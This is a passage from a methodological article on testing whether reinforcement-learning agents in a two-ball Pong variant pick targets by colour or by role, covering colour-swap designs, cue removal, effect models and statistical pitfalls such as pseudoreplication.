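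Since the trajectories were the same at every score, only the display can explain a systematic change in an agent's choices. The size of the changes is less clear, because the analysis standardised each agent's results to show whether it took B1 more or less often than usual. An agent that normally takes B1 in 20% of its hits and rises to 30% at certain scores would appear to shift towards B1, although it still takes B2 most of the time.

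The two thresholds may have different explanations. The game ends when the agent reaches 41 points, so at 40 a single hit on B2 can finish it, and preferring B2 then could be part of a sensible strategy. The opponent reaching 10 has no comparable effect on the game, but if the display has no leading zero, a second digit appears and suddenly adds bright pixels at the top of the screen. An agent could respond to those pixels without having learned anything about how the match was going. Comparing a jump at 10 with one at, say, 14 on an altered display would help to tell these possibilities apart.

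If an experimenter ran the original colours at 0–0 and the swapped colours at 0–11, some v2 agents would change their choice for reasons unrelated to colour.

### When agents chose partners by colour

An experiment with several agents also involved a choice between visible colour and useful behaviour. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a game in which six players cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples. A boat moves quickly only if both players paddle properly. Some players "flail" instead, which slows the boat and penalises a partner who is paddling. Each player is purple or teal and wears a 2-by-2-pixel badge that identifies it throughout an episode.

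The experimenters trained each new agent among 20 pre-trained players. Half of these players paddled and half flailed, and half were purple and half teal. The experimenters varied how well colour predicted behaviour. At one extreme, all the purple players paddled and all the teal ones flailed; at the midpoint, colour did not predict behaviour at all. They then tested the agent among unfamiliar players whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

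To measure the result, they counted how often the agent shared a boat with each type of player and calculated a discrimination index:

D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

The first letter after P stands for purple or teal, and the second for cooperator (a player who paddles) or defector (one who flails). An agent that shared 20 boats with purple cooperators, 20 with purple defectors and none with teal players would score 20 + 20 − 0 − 0 = 40. An agent that shared 20 boats with purple cooperators, 20 with teal cooperators and none with defectors would score −40. An agent that chose at random would usually score between −10 and 10.

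Agents from communities where colour strongly predicted behaviour kept choosing by colour in the test, and the index rose roughly in line with the strength of the association in training. This was sensible before the first race, when colour was their only information. By the last of eight races, they had had many chances to see who paddled, yet the average index for agents without memory rose from 8.7 at the start to 13.2 at the end. For agents with memory, it fell from 6.8 to 4.6. These averages include agents from communities with little or no bias, so they understate how strongly the most biased agents relied on colour.

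Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected the agents with memory to do better, since their observations contained the information they needed. But to use it, an agent had to watch how a boat moved, connect that movement with a four-pixel badge and remember the badge until the next race, whereas colour was visible at once. An inventory of cues should therefore record when each cue is visible and whether the agent needs memory to use it. The Pong agents, which remember only four frames, can use the opponent's paddle when making a choice but can't use what B2 did at the other end of the field.

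### Comparing input images and removing cues

An experimenter can find most of these cues by subtracting one input image from another. Take a moment in a trial when B1 is white and on the upper path, and B2 is yellow and on the lower path. Save the four processed frames, then run the trial again with one of three changes and subtract the new frames from the old ones:

| Change in the second run | What the subtraction leaves |
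|---|---|
| The balls exchange colours | Everything the colour swap alters |
| The balls exchange paths | Every cue that separates the balls |
| The balls exchange both colours and paths | Every cue except colour |

The last comparison is the most useful. Both images have a white ball on the upper path and a yellow one on the lower path, so any difference between the images comes from something other than the balls. In Pong, the opponent's paddle would differ, because it follows B1 to a different height in each image. If the images matched throughout the trial, colour would be the only cue. Each run needs to start early enough for the opponent to get into position under the game's normal rules.

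The first comparison checks the swap itself. For two balls of 2 by 2 pixels, the difference should contain 32 non-zero values out of 28,224 (four pixels per ball in each of four frames), all either 10 or −10. If every value is zero, the agent has no access to the colour difference. If values change elsewhere on the screen, the swap has altered something besides colour. The experimenter should convert the pixel values to signed numbers before subtracting, because the usual 8-bit format can't hold negative values and would turn 226 − 236 into 246.

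Subtraction reveals the available cues. To find out which of them the agent uses, the experimenter keeps the network frozen, removes one cue, and repeats the same forced-choice trials. To remove colour, the experimenter can give both balls the same grey level, such as 231, which is halfway between the original two. An agent that still prefers B1 must have another way to recognise it. To test the opponent's paddle, the experimenter can hold it halfway between the two balls or make it follow B2. The second option keeps the scene looking like ordinary play, with the paddle level with one of the balls. If the agent then chooses B2 more often, it has been using the paddle.

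Removing cues one at a time can miss a cue that has a backup. Suppose an agent can recognise B1 by either its brightness or the opponent's paddle. It might take B1 in 90 of 100 trials with both cues present, and still in 90 when the experimenter either makes the colours equal or holds the paddle in the middle. The figure would fall to about 50 only when the experimenter does both. After the single removals, it is therefore worth removing cues in pairs, or all but one.

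Motion is harder to remove without disrupting play. Repeating one frame four times would hide the balls' movement, but the agent also needs that movement to predict where they will arrive. If it then hit both balls less often, that would show that it could no longer play properly, but little about how it told them apart. Hiding an object can cause the same problem.

Another approach is to remove a cue during training and see what new agents learn to use instead. Beylier and colleagues did this with a simulated arm that had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. Because the buttons never moved, the agent could find them from its joint positions alone. When the experimenters shifted the buttons by 10 centimetres at random during training, the new agents attended significantly more to them (p = 0.009). A second measure of attention differed in the same direction, but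 the statistical test was inconclusive. The new agents also scored far lower on average (−4.5 compared with 76.4), so their greater attention to the buttons may partly reflect weaker mastery of the task.

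## Choosing when to swap the colours

Experimenters can train an agent, freeze its network and swap the colours only for the test, or they can swap the colours first and train new agents from scratch. Either experiment can produce the result that agents "still preferred B1 after the colours changed", but only the swap on a frozen network tests whether an agent was relying on colour.

### Before or after training

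Swapping the colours after training tests the same network under both colourings. Because the weights are the same, if the agent takes B1 with the original colours and B2 with the swapped ones, the colours must have caused the change. The test shows which cue this particular network uses.

A swap before training compares two groups of agents. One group learns v1 with a white B1 and a yellow B2, the other learns it with the colours reversed, and each group takes the forced-choice test in the colours it learned. If both groups take B1 in 90 of 100 trials, they could be following either role or colour. Training rewards each group for going after whichever colour scores, so the first group could have learned to take the white ball and the second to take the yellow one.

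This design can detect a colour that attracts agents regardless of the ball's role. A brighter ball might have more influence on an untrained network, for example, and training might never fully undo that. Agents would then take B1 less often if they had learned with a yellow B1 than with a white one.

Combining both training colours with both test colours makes the difference clear. The table shows which ball a v1 agent would mostly take under three rules, assuming that some cue other than colour also marks B1. An agent with a "learned colour rule" takes the colour that scored in its training. An agent with a "fixed pull towards white" takes the white ball whichever colour scored in its training.

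| B1 in training | B1 in the test | Role-following | Learned colour rule | Fixed pull towards white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | B1 | B1 | B1 |
| White | Yellow | B1 | B2 | B2 |
| Yellow | Yellow | B1 | B1 | B2 |
| Yellow | White | B1 | B2 | B1 |

A swap before training compares the two rows in which the training and test colours match. Role-following and a learned colour rule both predict B1 in those rows, so the comparison can't separate them. A swap after training compares two rows with the same training colours, and the two rules predict different balls once the colours are swapped. But it can't show whether agents trained with a white B1 learned to prefer white or would have preferred it anyway. Running all four combinations answers both questions and requires no more training than a swap before training.

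Swapping the colours after training gives a result for each agent, while swapping them before training gives only a difference between groups, because no agent in one group has an exact counterpart in the other. Even two runs with the same seed will diverge once their input images differ. Swapping after training also takes far less compute, since it needs a few hundred short trials instead of millions of training steps.

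### When colour is the only cue

If colour is the only thing that separates B1 from B2 in the agent's input, the experimenter can work out the result of a colour swap after training without running it. For example, if a white B1 is on the upper path and a yellow B2 is on the lower path, swapping the colours puts the yellow ball on the upper path and the white ball on the lower one. The same images occur in the original colours when the balls exchange paths, as they do in the second trial of a balanced pair. A frozen network that always takes its highest-rated action will respond to the same images in the same way, so if it went to a white B1 on the lower path, it will also go to a white B2 there.

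Over a full set of balanced pairs, this gives an exact result:

hits on B1 after the swap = hits on B2 before the swap

Suppose an agent makes 200 choices in the original colours and takes B1 in 180, B2 in 14 and neither in 6. After the swap it must take B1 in 14, B2 in 180 and neither in 6. (If the agent samples its actions at random, this holds on average.)

Only colour marks the role in the agent's input, so "take the white ball" is the best rule it could have learned. This reversal is therefore not a fault in the agent. A person who had learned that the white ball scores would make the same mistake if someone changed the colours without warning.

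The swap after training is therefore informative only if another cue marks the role in both training and the test trials. In v1, the opponent's paddle can be that cue because it follows B1. If it still follows B1 during the trials, an agent that switches to a white B2 has followed colour even though a usable alternative was on the screen. If the experimenter instead holds the paddle halfway between the balls and no other cue remains, even an agent that had learned to use the paddle can't identify B1 from it. The agent's result could then differ even though what it had learned was the same.

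The exact reversal also helps check whether the list of cues is complete. If the experimenter believes colour is the only cue, but the agent in the example takes B1 in 60 trials after the swap instead of 14, something else in the image must distinguish the balls.

An unchanged preference is easier to interpret, provided the colour difference reached the network. The agent must then be using some other cue, but the experimenter still has to remove cues to find out which one.

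### The colour swap in the Pong study

In the main text of the journal version of the Pong study, Beylier and colleagues present a colour swap as a test of whether agents relied on pixel values in the forced-choice trials. They report that swapping the colours "did not alter these preferences" and conclude that the choices reflected "learned relevance rather than low-level cues". Most readers would take this to mean that trained agents kept choosing the same ball after its colour changed.

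The appendix they cite for this result describes a different experiment. They trained 20 new agents on each game with the colours of B1 and B2 swapped, then measured the agents' attention profiles (the share of the network's input relevance that fell on each object). They compared these profiles with those of 50 agents per game trained in the original colours. Under both colourings, v1 agents attended more to B1 and v2 agents more to B2. The appendix gives no choice frequencies for the new agents and doesn't describe testing any agent in colours other than the ones it was trained on.

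This swap happens before training, so a learned colour rule could explain the result as well as role-following could. An original v1 agent that follows white would attend mostly to the white ball, and a new v1 agent that follows yellow would attend mostly to the yellow ball. In each case that ball is B1, so the two attention profiles would look alike even if none of the agents could recognise B1 in any other colour.

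The main text may instead refer to a forced-choice test that the new agents took in their own colours, whose numbers are not in the appendix. That would fill the gap between attention and choice, but the problem of timing would remain, because newly trained agents that prefer a yellow B1 could still be following yellow.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a ball's role during training determines which ball agents come to attend to most, even when the other ball is given the brighter colour. The original agents had already provided some evidence for this. B1 was white in both v1 and v2, yet v2 agents favoured the yellow B2, so any preference for white could be overridden. The swap adds evidence for v1, where the favoured ball had always been white.

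White could still increase attention to a ball somewhat without changing which ball comes first. Beylier and colleagues describe the overall pattern as unchanged and plot the averages with their standard deviations, but they don't report a statistical test of the difference between the two colourings. With groups of 50 and 20 agents, an ordinary significance test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

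The phrase "learned relevance rather than low-level cues" also contrasts two compatible things, since an agent can learn that a low-level cue is relevant. If white always goes with scoring, learning to follow white is a way of learning what matters in v1. And if an agent kept choosing B1 after the colours were swapped with its network frozen, it might be relying on another simple cue, such as the height of the opponent's paddle.

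Earlier versions help to explain how the mismatch arose. Beylier and colleagues introduced the forced-choice test in the June 2024 version, whose main text doesn't mention a colour swap. In a workshop version, they presented the swap as a check on their attention measure, again with newly trained agents. The swap made sense for that purpose because the measure then multiplied pixel values by network weights, so a brighter ball could have received more attention merely for being brighter. The journal version uses the same kind of swap to support a claim about the agents' choices, which needs a different experiment.

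That experiment would need only 200 trials per agent and no further training. The 50 original agents and 20 new ones for each game could all take the same 100 forced-choice trials in both colourings, which would fill all four rows of the table above. Beylier and colleagues already used the necessary method elsewhere in the journal version, when they recoloured the bricks in the Atari game Breakout without training the agents on the new colours.

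Adding the v0 agents to the forced-choice test would be useful, because the original agents learned with a white ball and the new ones with a yellow ball. If each group chose its familiar colour, whichever ball had it, familiarity alone would be enough to produce colour-following.

Beylier and colleagues' article in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* doesn't report a colour swap on frozen agents, so the published evidence leaves open whether the agents chose B1 by its colour. The study's code or its review discussion on OpenReview might include such a test. The result is hard to predict because it depends partly on what the opponent's paddle does during the trials. If the paddle gives no information about B1 and no other cue remains, v1 agents that prefer B1 will have to reverse their choices.

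### Giving both objects the same colour

Swapping the colours on a frozen network makes colour conflict with the other cues. If the agent then switches to B2, it may be unable to recognise B1 without colour, or it may recognise B1 by another cue but give colour more weight. Making both balls the same colour distinguishes these explanations, because the agent then has only the other cues to tell the balls apart.

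Consider two agents with the following results, counting hits on B1 in 100 balanced trials:

| Agent | Original colours | Colours swapped | Both balls the same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 15 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 15 | 50 |

The swap alone does not distinguish the two agents. In the same-colour trials, agent A can usually still find B1, even though it follows colour when the cues conflict. Agent B does no better than chance in those trials. To become more robust, agent A might only need to learn to give an existing cue more weight, while agent B would have to learn a new one.

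If the balls have the same colour and nothing else distinguishes them, the network receives identical inputs in both halves of a balanced pair. The agent therefore goes to the same place both times, taking B1 once and B2 once. The total can differ from an exactly even split only if some cue remains or the agent's actions are partly random, so the same-colour condition is a good test of the experimental set-up.

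Running the condition with two white balls and again with two yellow ones is useful because a colour-follower may treat these scenes differently. It will probably hit one of the white balls, since both have the colour it learned to follow, but it may let both yellow balls go by. Its hits could be evenly divided in both cases, so the difference would show only in the number of misses. A role-follower should hit B1 in both. Using a single intermediate shade avoids favouring either colour but introduces a brightness that neither ball had in training.

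### Giving both objects new colours

After a swap, the network receives familiar brightness values in an unfamiliar arrangement. An experimenter can also give both balls colours that neither had during training. An agent that follows roles should still take B1, but one that follows colour won't find the colour it learned, so its choices might split evenly or favour whichever ball looks more like the old target.

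A single pair of new colours may not distinguish an agent that follows the role from one that follows the brighter ball. Suppose B1 gets a grey level of 206 and B2 gets 196, which preserves the original difference of 10 levels. An agent that follows the brighter ball will take B1 and appear to follow the role. The experimenter should therefore repeat the trials with B1 at 196 and B2 at 206. An agent that follows the role will take B1 again, while one that follows brightness will switch to B2.

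New colours can also show what kind of colour rule an agent has learned. A v1 agent that reverses its choice after a swap might be looking for a grey level near 236 or choosing the brighter ball. If we keep B1 at 236 and raise B2 to 246, an agent that looks for 236 stays with B1, while one that compares brightness moves to B2. This test works best for agents already known to follow colour, since an agent that follows role would also stay with B1.

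New colours can also be used to check for a general breakdown in play. If the agent returns balls as well as ever in several new colour pairs, unfamiliar brightness alone is unlikely to explain a change of preference after the swap. If it misses most balls in new colours, it may have trouble detecting or tracking them, and those trials provide little evidence about its preferences. Trials with one recoloured ball at a time can help locate the problem. A poor result in new colours does not by itself invalidate the swap, because the swap uses only brightness values the agent knows.

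### Swapping during play

An agent that can remember what it saw earlier in a trial might identify B1 at the start and then track it by its movement. Swapping the colours while the balls are in flight tests whether the agent stays with B1 or switches to the ball that now has B1's original colour.

Swapping the colours mid-trial adds almost nothing for the Pong agents, whose only memory is a stack of four frames. If those frames are consecutive, the first three inputs after the swap contain a mixture of old and new colours. From the fourth input on, every frame shows the new colours, and the network has no record of the old ones. If the balls and paddles are in the same positions, it must then respond exactly as it would in a trial with swapped colours from the start.

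For an agent with longer memory, the experimenter can begin with the opponent's paddle following B1, as it does in the normal game. Once the agent has had time to use this cue, the experimenter holds the paddle still and swaps the colours. The agent can now identify B1's role only from its history, as the ball that the paddle used to follow and that is still moving along the same path. An agent that takes B1 must have carried information forward from the first part of the trial. Control trials should stop the paddle in the same way without swapping the colours, since the sudden stop could itself disturb the agent. The experimenter also needs to reset the agent's memory before each trial.

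The swap needs to happen early enough for the agent to reach the other ball. Suppose the balls will arrive 30 pixels apart, and a 12-pixel paddle is centred where B1 will arrive. To touch B2, the paddle has to travel 30 − 6 = 24 pixels, which takes 12 frames at 2 pixels per frame. The balls cover 48 pixels in that time. If the swap happens when they are less than 48 pixels from the paddle, even an agent that follows colour perfectly will hit B1, and the experimenter could mistake this for evidence of role-following.

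A swap during play can also reveal an agent that uses colour only as a temporary label. If the colours change at random between games, the agent has to find out each time which ball scores. In v1 it could do so by watching which ball passes a paddle just before the displayed score changes. It could then remember that ball's colour and follow it until the game ends. Once it had seen a point, it would take B1 under either colouring, so it would look like a role-follower in any comparison between games. If the colours changed halfway through a game, it would go after the wrong ball, at least until the next point.

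### Changing colours or roles during training

Changing the colours throughout training is a different experiment, because it changes what the agent is rewarded for learning. In ordinary v1, the role rule and the colour rule earn the same reward. If the ball colours are assigned by coin toss at the start of each game, "take the white ball" leads to the wrong ball in half of all games. Each time the agent gives up B1 for a white B2, it loses a point that an agent following the role rule would have saved. Training therefore favours the role rule, provided the agent has another cue for recognising B1.

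The colours need not be swapped in half of the games. If they are swapped in a fraction e of games, a colour-follower goes for the wrong ball in that fraction of forced choices and scores on average e points less per choice than a role-follower. Even rare exceptions can strongly affect what agents learn, as Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the coin in 2% of training levels.

Training agents with changing colours tests whether the same network and training method can learn the role. It doesn't establish which cue the original agents used, because they were trained differently. If agents trained with changing colours follow B1 and agents trained with fixed colours follow white, the fixed colours explain the difference better than a limit of the network does.

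Pennisi, Budiono and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Flexible Role Binding in AI Agents*, tested a harder version of this idea, in which two objects kept their appearance but exchanged roles between levels. They used a simplified form of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, with a white figure called Baba and a flag in a 6-by-6-cell playing area. The agent controlled one of them and had to move it to the other within 20 steps. Word blocks at the top of the screen assigned the roles. When they read "Baba is you" and "flag is win", the agent controlled the figure and the flag was the goal. In other levels, the words assigned the opposite roles.

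An agent could not solve this task from appearance alone, because the same picture of a figure and a flag required opposite moves depending on the words, which were the only visible cue to the roles. To test whether agents had learned the rule or memorised levels, Pennisi and colleagues let the goal appear in 60% of the cells during training and used the remaining 40% for testing.

Two easier tasks served as comparisons. In one, the agent always controlled the figure and the goal was always the flag. In the other, some levels used a rock and a skull instead, but each object still had only one role. An agent could learn that it controlled either the figure or the rock without using the words.

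The agents used a type of convolutional network common in research on Atari games. The table gives the share of levels they completed. "Supervised" means the network learned to copy the best moves, which the researchers had calculated in advance, instead of learning from reward.

| Task | Type of training | Goal in training cells | Goal in new cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Reinforcement | 100% | 96% |
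| Two pairs of objects, fixed roles | Reinforcement | 98% | 94% |
| Changing roles, with measures against memorising | Reinforcement | 38% | 15% |
| Changing roles, without those measures | Reinforcement | 95% | 4% |
| Changing roles | Supervised | 98% | 9% |
| Changing roles, plus a marker showing the roles | Supervised | 96% | 78% |
| Changing roles, plus irrelevant objects | Supervised | 100% | 67% |

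Agents trained on changing roles completed 95% of familiar levels but only 4% of levels with the goal in new cells, fewer than the 22% completed by an agent that moved at random. They had not simply learned to follow appearance, because an agent that always behaved as if it controlled the white figure would have completed about half the levels if both assignments of roles were equally common. The trained agents had probably memorised moves for particular arrangements. Pennisi and colleagues also concluded that the agents were memorising.

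The agents' difficulty lay largely in reading the words. When the researchers added a green dot for one assignment of roles and an orange square for the other, success in new cells rose to 78%. Bypassing the image and feeding the roles directly into a later part of the network raised it to 67%, compared with 4% for a network trained for the same number of updates without this help. The network could evidently act on the roles once it had them in a simple form. (The version with the dot and square also had half as many possible states, which may have made it somewhat easier.)

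More varied training also helped. Adding two irrelevant objects to each level, which the agent could not interact with, raised success in new cells from 9% to 67% after 10,000 updates. The larger training set, which had 10,000 examples instead of 2,900, could explain part of this gain but not all of it. When both sets had 10,000 examples and training lasted 2,000 updates, success was 54% with irrelevant objects and 6% with random noise in the image. The 67% figure comes from one successful run, and Pennisi and colleagues describe this training as unstable.

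The task with two pairs of objects shows that colour can remain a useful cue even with more colours in training, if each colour keeps its role. An agent that sees B1 in white or green and B2 in yellow or red can learn to take the white or green ball. Training discourages colour-following only if the same colour appears on B1 in some games and on B2 in others.

Changing the colours in this way still may not produce agents that follow the role. To use the opponent's paddle as a cue in v1, the network has to compare the paddle's height with that of each of the two balls, which could be harder to learn than "take the brighter ball". The paddle is probably easier to use than a line of word blocks, and the Pong agents have other reasons to track it, so the failure in the grid game doesn't mean that agents will fail in Pong. But if agents trained with changing colours performed badly, the experimenter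 would need to check whether a simpler cue to the role helped before concluding that they could not learn to follow the role.

### Comparing the conditions

The final table lists the results expected from v1 agents in balanced forced-choice trials. It assumes that a cue other than colour marks B1 during both training and testing, and that the colour difference reaches the network. In the condition where the colours swap during play, the agent has enough memory to track B1 and enough time to change direction. "Mixed use" describes an agent that uses both colour and another cue, and "breakdown" describes one that plays poorly when its input looks unfamiliar. The two can give similar counts of B1, so the table also includes misses.

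| Condition | Role-following | Colour-following | Mixed use | Breakdown on unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | B1 | B1 | B1 | B1, because the input is familiar |
| Swap after training | B1 | B2 | Depends on which cue has more weight; few extra misses | No clear preference; more misses |
| Swap before training, tested in the colours learned | B1 | B1, by following the new colour | B1 | B1, because the input is familiar |
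| Both balls the same colour | B1 | Even split; possibly more misses if both have the colour of B2 | B1, perhaps less often | No clear preference; more misses |
| Both balls in new colours | B1 | Even split, or the ball more like the old target | B1, perhaps less often | No clear preference; more misses |
| Swap during play | Stays with B1 | Switches to B2 | Stays or switches, depending on the weight of each cue | Hesitates or misses both |
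| Colours reassigned in every training game | B1 under both colourings | B1 in about half the games | B1, more often in one colouring | Little effect, because both colourings are familiar |

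## Counting choices and testing for a change

The table of predictions lists the ball that each kind of agent would take most often, but an experiment produces counts, such as 84 hits on B1 in 100 trials before the swap and 50 after it. A small model turns these counts into separate estimates for role and colour.

### Separating the two effects

Let p be the share of trials in which an agent takes the target-role object when the balls have their original colours, and let q be that share after the experimenter freezes the agent's network and swaps the colours. For a v1 agent, the target-role object is B1. Suppose for now that the agent takes one ball in every trial and that each ball appears equally often in each position, so an agent with no preference would take B1 half the time.

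The simplest model assumes that role and colour each shift this share by a fixed amount, r for role and c for colour. In the original colours, both shifts favour B1. After the swap, role still favours B1, but colour favours B2:

p = ½ + r + c

q = ½ + r − c

Adding the two equations removes c, and subtracting them removes r:

role effect: r = (p + q − 1)/2

colour effect: c = (p − q)/2

Since p and q lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of the two effects can't add up to more than ½. An agent that always follows the role has a role effect of ½ and a colour effect of 0. The role effect includes every cue to the role other than colour, such as the opponent's paddle.

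Here are three invented agents, which all look the same before the swap:

| Invented agent | p | q | Role effect | Colour effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| E | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Agent C follows role, and agent D reverses its choices completely. Agent E may give both cues equal weight or hit balls at random when the colours are unfamiliar, so interpreting its choices also requires the same-colour and new-colour trials.

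With 100 trials in each colouring, the standard error of the colour effect is about 0.03. That is precise enough to tell the three agents apart, but not to show that C ignores colour entirely, since its true colour effect could easily be 0.05.

Two equations with two unknowns always have a solution, so p and q alone can't show whether the additive model is right. Trials with two balls of the same colour can test the model, because they remove the colour effect and the predicted share is then ½ + r. Agents A and B from the previous section both took B1 in 90 trials before the swap and 15 after it, which gives a role effect of 0.025 and a prediction of about 0.53. Agent B's share in same-colour trials was 0.50, which fits the prediction. Agent A took B1 in 80 of 100 same-colour trials, far more than predicted. A single role effect can't describe an agent that relies on other cues mainly when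 it can't tell the balls apart by colour.

### When a logistic model is better

The additive model also has trouble near 0 and 1. If a better starting position for the paddle normally adds 0.20 to the share of hits on B1, the model predicts a share of 1.04 for agent C, which is impossible. A logistic model avoids this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ρ + κ

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ρ − κ

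Here ρ is the role effect and κ is the colour effect. Suppose one agent's rate of taking B1 falls from 0.98 to 0.90 after the swap, and another's falls from 0.54 to 0.46. Both have an additive colour effect of 0.04. But the first agent now fails to take B1 five times as often as before, while the second fails only about 1.2 times as often. The logistic colour effects, 0.85 and 0.16, reflect that difference.

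The logistic model is the better choice when shares lie near 0 or 1, or when the trials also vary in something like distance or brightness and the experimenter wants to estimate all the effects together. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, for example, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's left-right choices at different motion strengths. The slope measured the agent's sensitivity to motion, and the motion strength at which it chose both sides equally often measured its bias.

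For shares in the middle of the range, additive effects are easier to read, since a change of 0.10 means ten trials in a hundred. They can also be calculated when an agent takes B1 in every trial, whereas the log-odds are then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a trial to each count. Neither model fits agent A. The logistic model predicts 0.56 in the same-colour trials, still far from the observed 0.80.

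### Why each agent needs its own point

Suppose 20 agents each take B1 at a rate of 0.84 before the swap, and their average rate afterwards is 0.50. All 20 could be like agent E, or ten could be pure role-followers that stay at 0.84 and ten pure colour-followers that drop to 0.16. In the mixed group, the average role and colour effects would both be 0.17, even though no agent uses both cues.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in the scores of 1,000 agents trained with the same algorithm on Mountain Car, a simple driving task. The average score was about −425, but a typical agent scored about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250.

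Plotting each agent's q against its p separates the possibilities. Role-followers lie near the line q = p, colour-followers near q = 1 − p, and agents like E around q = 0.50. If all 20 agents had a true q of 0.50, their measured values over 100 trials each would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 from chance alone. In the divided group, the standard deviation is about 0.35.

A confidence interval for the average can hide the division because it describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of agents grows. For 2,000 agents divided the same way, the 95% interval would run from about 0.485 to 0.515, and no agent's true q would be near it. Patterson and colleagues describe an alternative, tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a chosen share of agents, such as 90%, and don't shrink to zero width as more agents are added.

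Even a plot of every agent can miss a rare type. If 5% of the agents a training method produces follow colour, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰). An interval for the share of colour-followers is therefore also worth reporting. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this for another kind of outcome. When none of 50 training seeds reached a certain stage of a task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new seed would reach it was 0 to 7.1%. If none of 20 agents follows colour, the same method gives an upper limit of 16%.

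### What counts as one observation

Twenty agents with 100 trials each make 2,000 choices, but these are not independent evidence about a training method, because each agent's 100 choices come from the same network. If a network's random starting weights happened to lead it to follow colour, that affects all 100 of its choices.

Counting such observations as independent is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a million data packets from a single simulation run as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The guide advises summarising each independent run by one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. For a colour swap, that number would be an agent's role effect, its colour effect or its change p − q.

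The error can be large. For n agents with m trials each, the squared standard error of the average q is roughly

SE² = s²/n + v/(nm)

where s is the standard deviation of the agents' true shares, and v is the average variance of a single choice. In the divided group, s is 0.34 and v is 0.13, so the first term is 0.0058 and the second only 0.00007. The standard error is about 0.08. Treating the 2,000 choices as independent gives 0.011, about seven times too small. More trials per agent would reduce only the second term, so the experimenter has to train more agents to get a better estimate.

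Researchers who study animals often make this mistake. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured the effects on their offspring. It found pseudoreplication in 46% of the experiments, and only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit.

However, there is a reasonable argument for counting trials in a swap on frozen networks. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can be randomly assigned to a treatment. An experimenter can randomly assign each trial to either colouring, which would make the trial the unit. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, discusses a similar case in which each mouse receives each of two treatments twice. Lazic and colleagues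 counted the four measurements from each mouse as independent. The reply argues that these measurements share the mouse's genetics, age and environment, so counting them separately can produce too many false positives if the claim is about mice in general.

That objection applies equally to trials that share a network. Trials are the right unit for the claim "this agent follows colour", but agents are the right unit for the claim "agents trained with A2C on v1 follow colour". When the colours are swapped before training, there is no conflict over the unit, because the experimenter assigns a colouring to a whole agent.

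### Using the same trajectories in both colourings

Each agent should face the same trajectories before and after the swap. With a fresh set of 100, the balls might happen to arrive where B1 is easier to reach, and p − q would change for reasons unrelated to colour.

Repeating the trajectories also reveals which choices changed. Agent C took B1 in 84 trials before the swap and 80 after it, and two very different patterns could lie behind those totals:

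| Choice before the swap → after it | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 → B1 | 80 | 66 |
| B1 → B2 | 4 | 18 |
| B2 → B1 | 0 | 14 |
| B2 → B2 | 16 | 2 |

The colour effect is 0.02 in both patterns. But in pattern 2 the agent changed its choice on 32 trajectories, and the changes mostly cancelled out. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action and only the colours differ between the two runs, colour must have caused each change. So colour can influence many of an agent's choices without giving it an overall preference for either colour. If the agent samples its actions, some choices will change by chance, and running it twice with the original colours shows how many to expect.

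McNemar's test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would produce. It requires a record of which trial in one colouring matches which trial in the other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept individual outcomes for each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so it couldn't use this test. Saving a trajectory number with every choice avoids that problem.

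The randomness in the game also has to match. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment. If both use one generator, a change in how many numbers the agent draws can change the situations it meets later, even with the same seed. For short trials, saving the starting positions and velocities in a file is simpler.

The analysis across agents should be paired as well, with one difference p − q for each agent. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *Training in experimental design and statistics is essential*, recommend a paired t-test when the same animal receives two treatments. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the effect of pairing on the variance of an estimated difference:

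Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) × Cov

Here n is the number of pairs and Cov is the covariance between the two results in a pair. Sharma simulated an economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The paired and unpaired analyses both estimated a change of −0.039 in a measure of wealth inequality. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes both decreases and increases in inequality.

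Sharma notes that pairing widens an interval when the paired values are negatively correlated, and a colour swap can easily produce a negative correlation. Among colour-followers, an agent with an especially strong preference for white will have a high p and a low q. One agent might have p = 0.90 and q = 0.10, and another p = 0.70 and q = 0.30, which gives changes of 0.80 and 0.40. Their role effects are identical because p + q is 1 for both. The paired analysis is still the right one here, since an unpaired analysis would understate how much the colour effect varies between agents.

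### Trials with no choice

The formulas for role and colour assume that the agent hits one of the two balls in every trial. When it hits neither, the result depends on how the experimenter counts that trial. Suppose an agent hits B1 in 84 trials and B2 in 16 before the swap. After the swap, it hits B1 in 40, B2 in 10 and neither in 50.

| Treatment of the 50 misses | q | Role effect | Colour effect |
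|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Count them as not taking B1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Count each as half a choice of each ball | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

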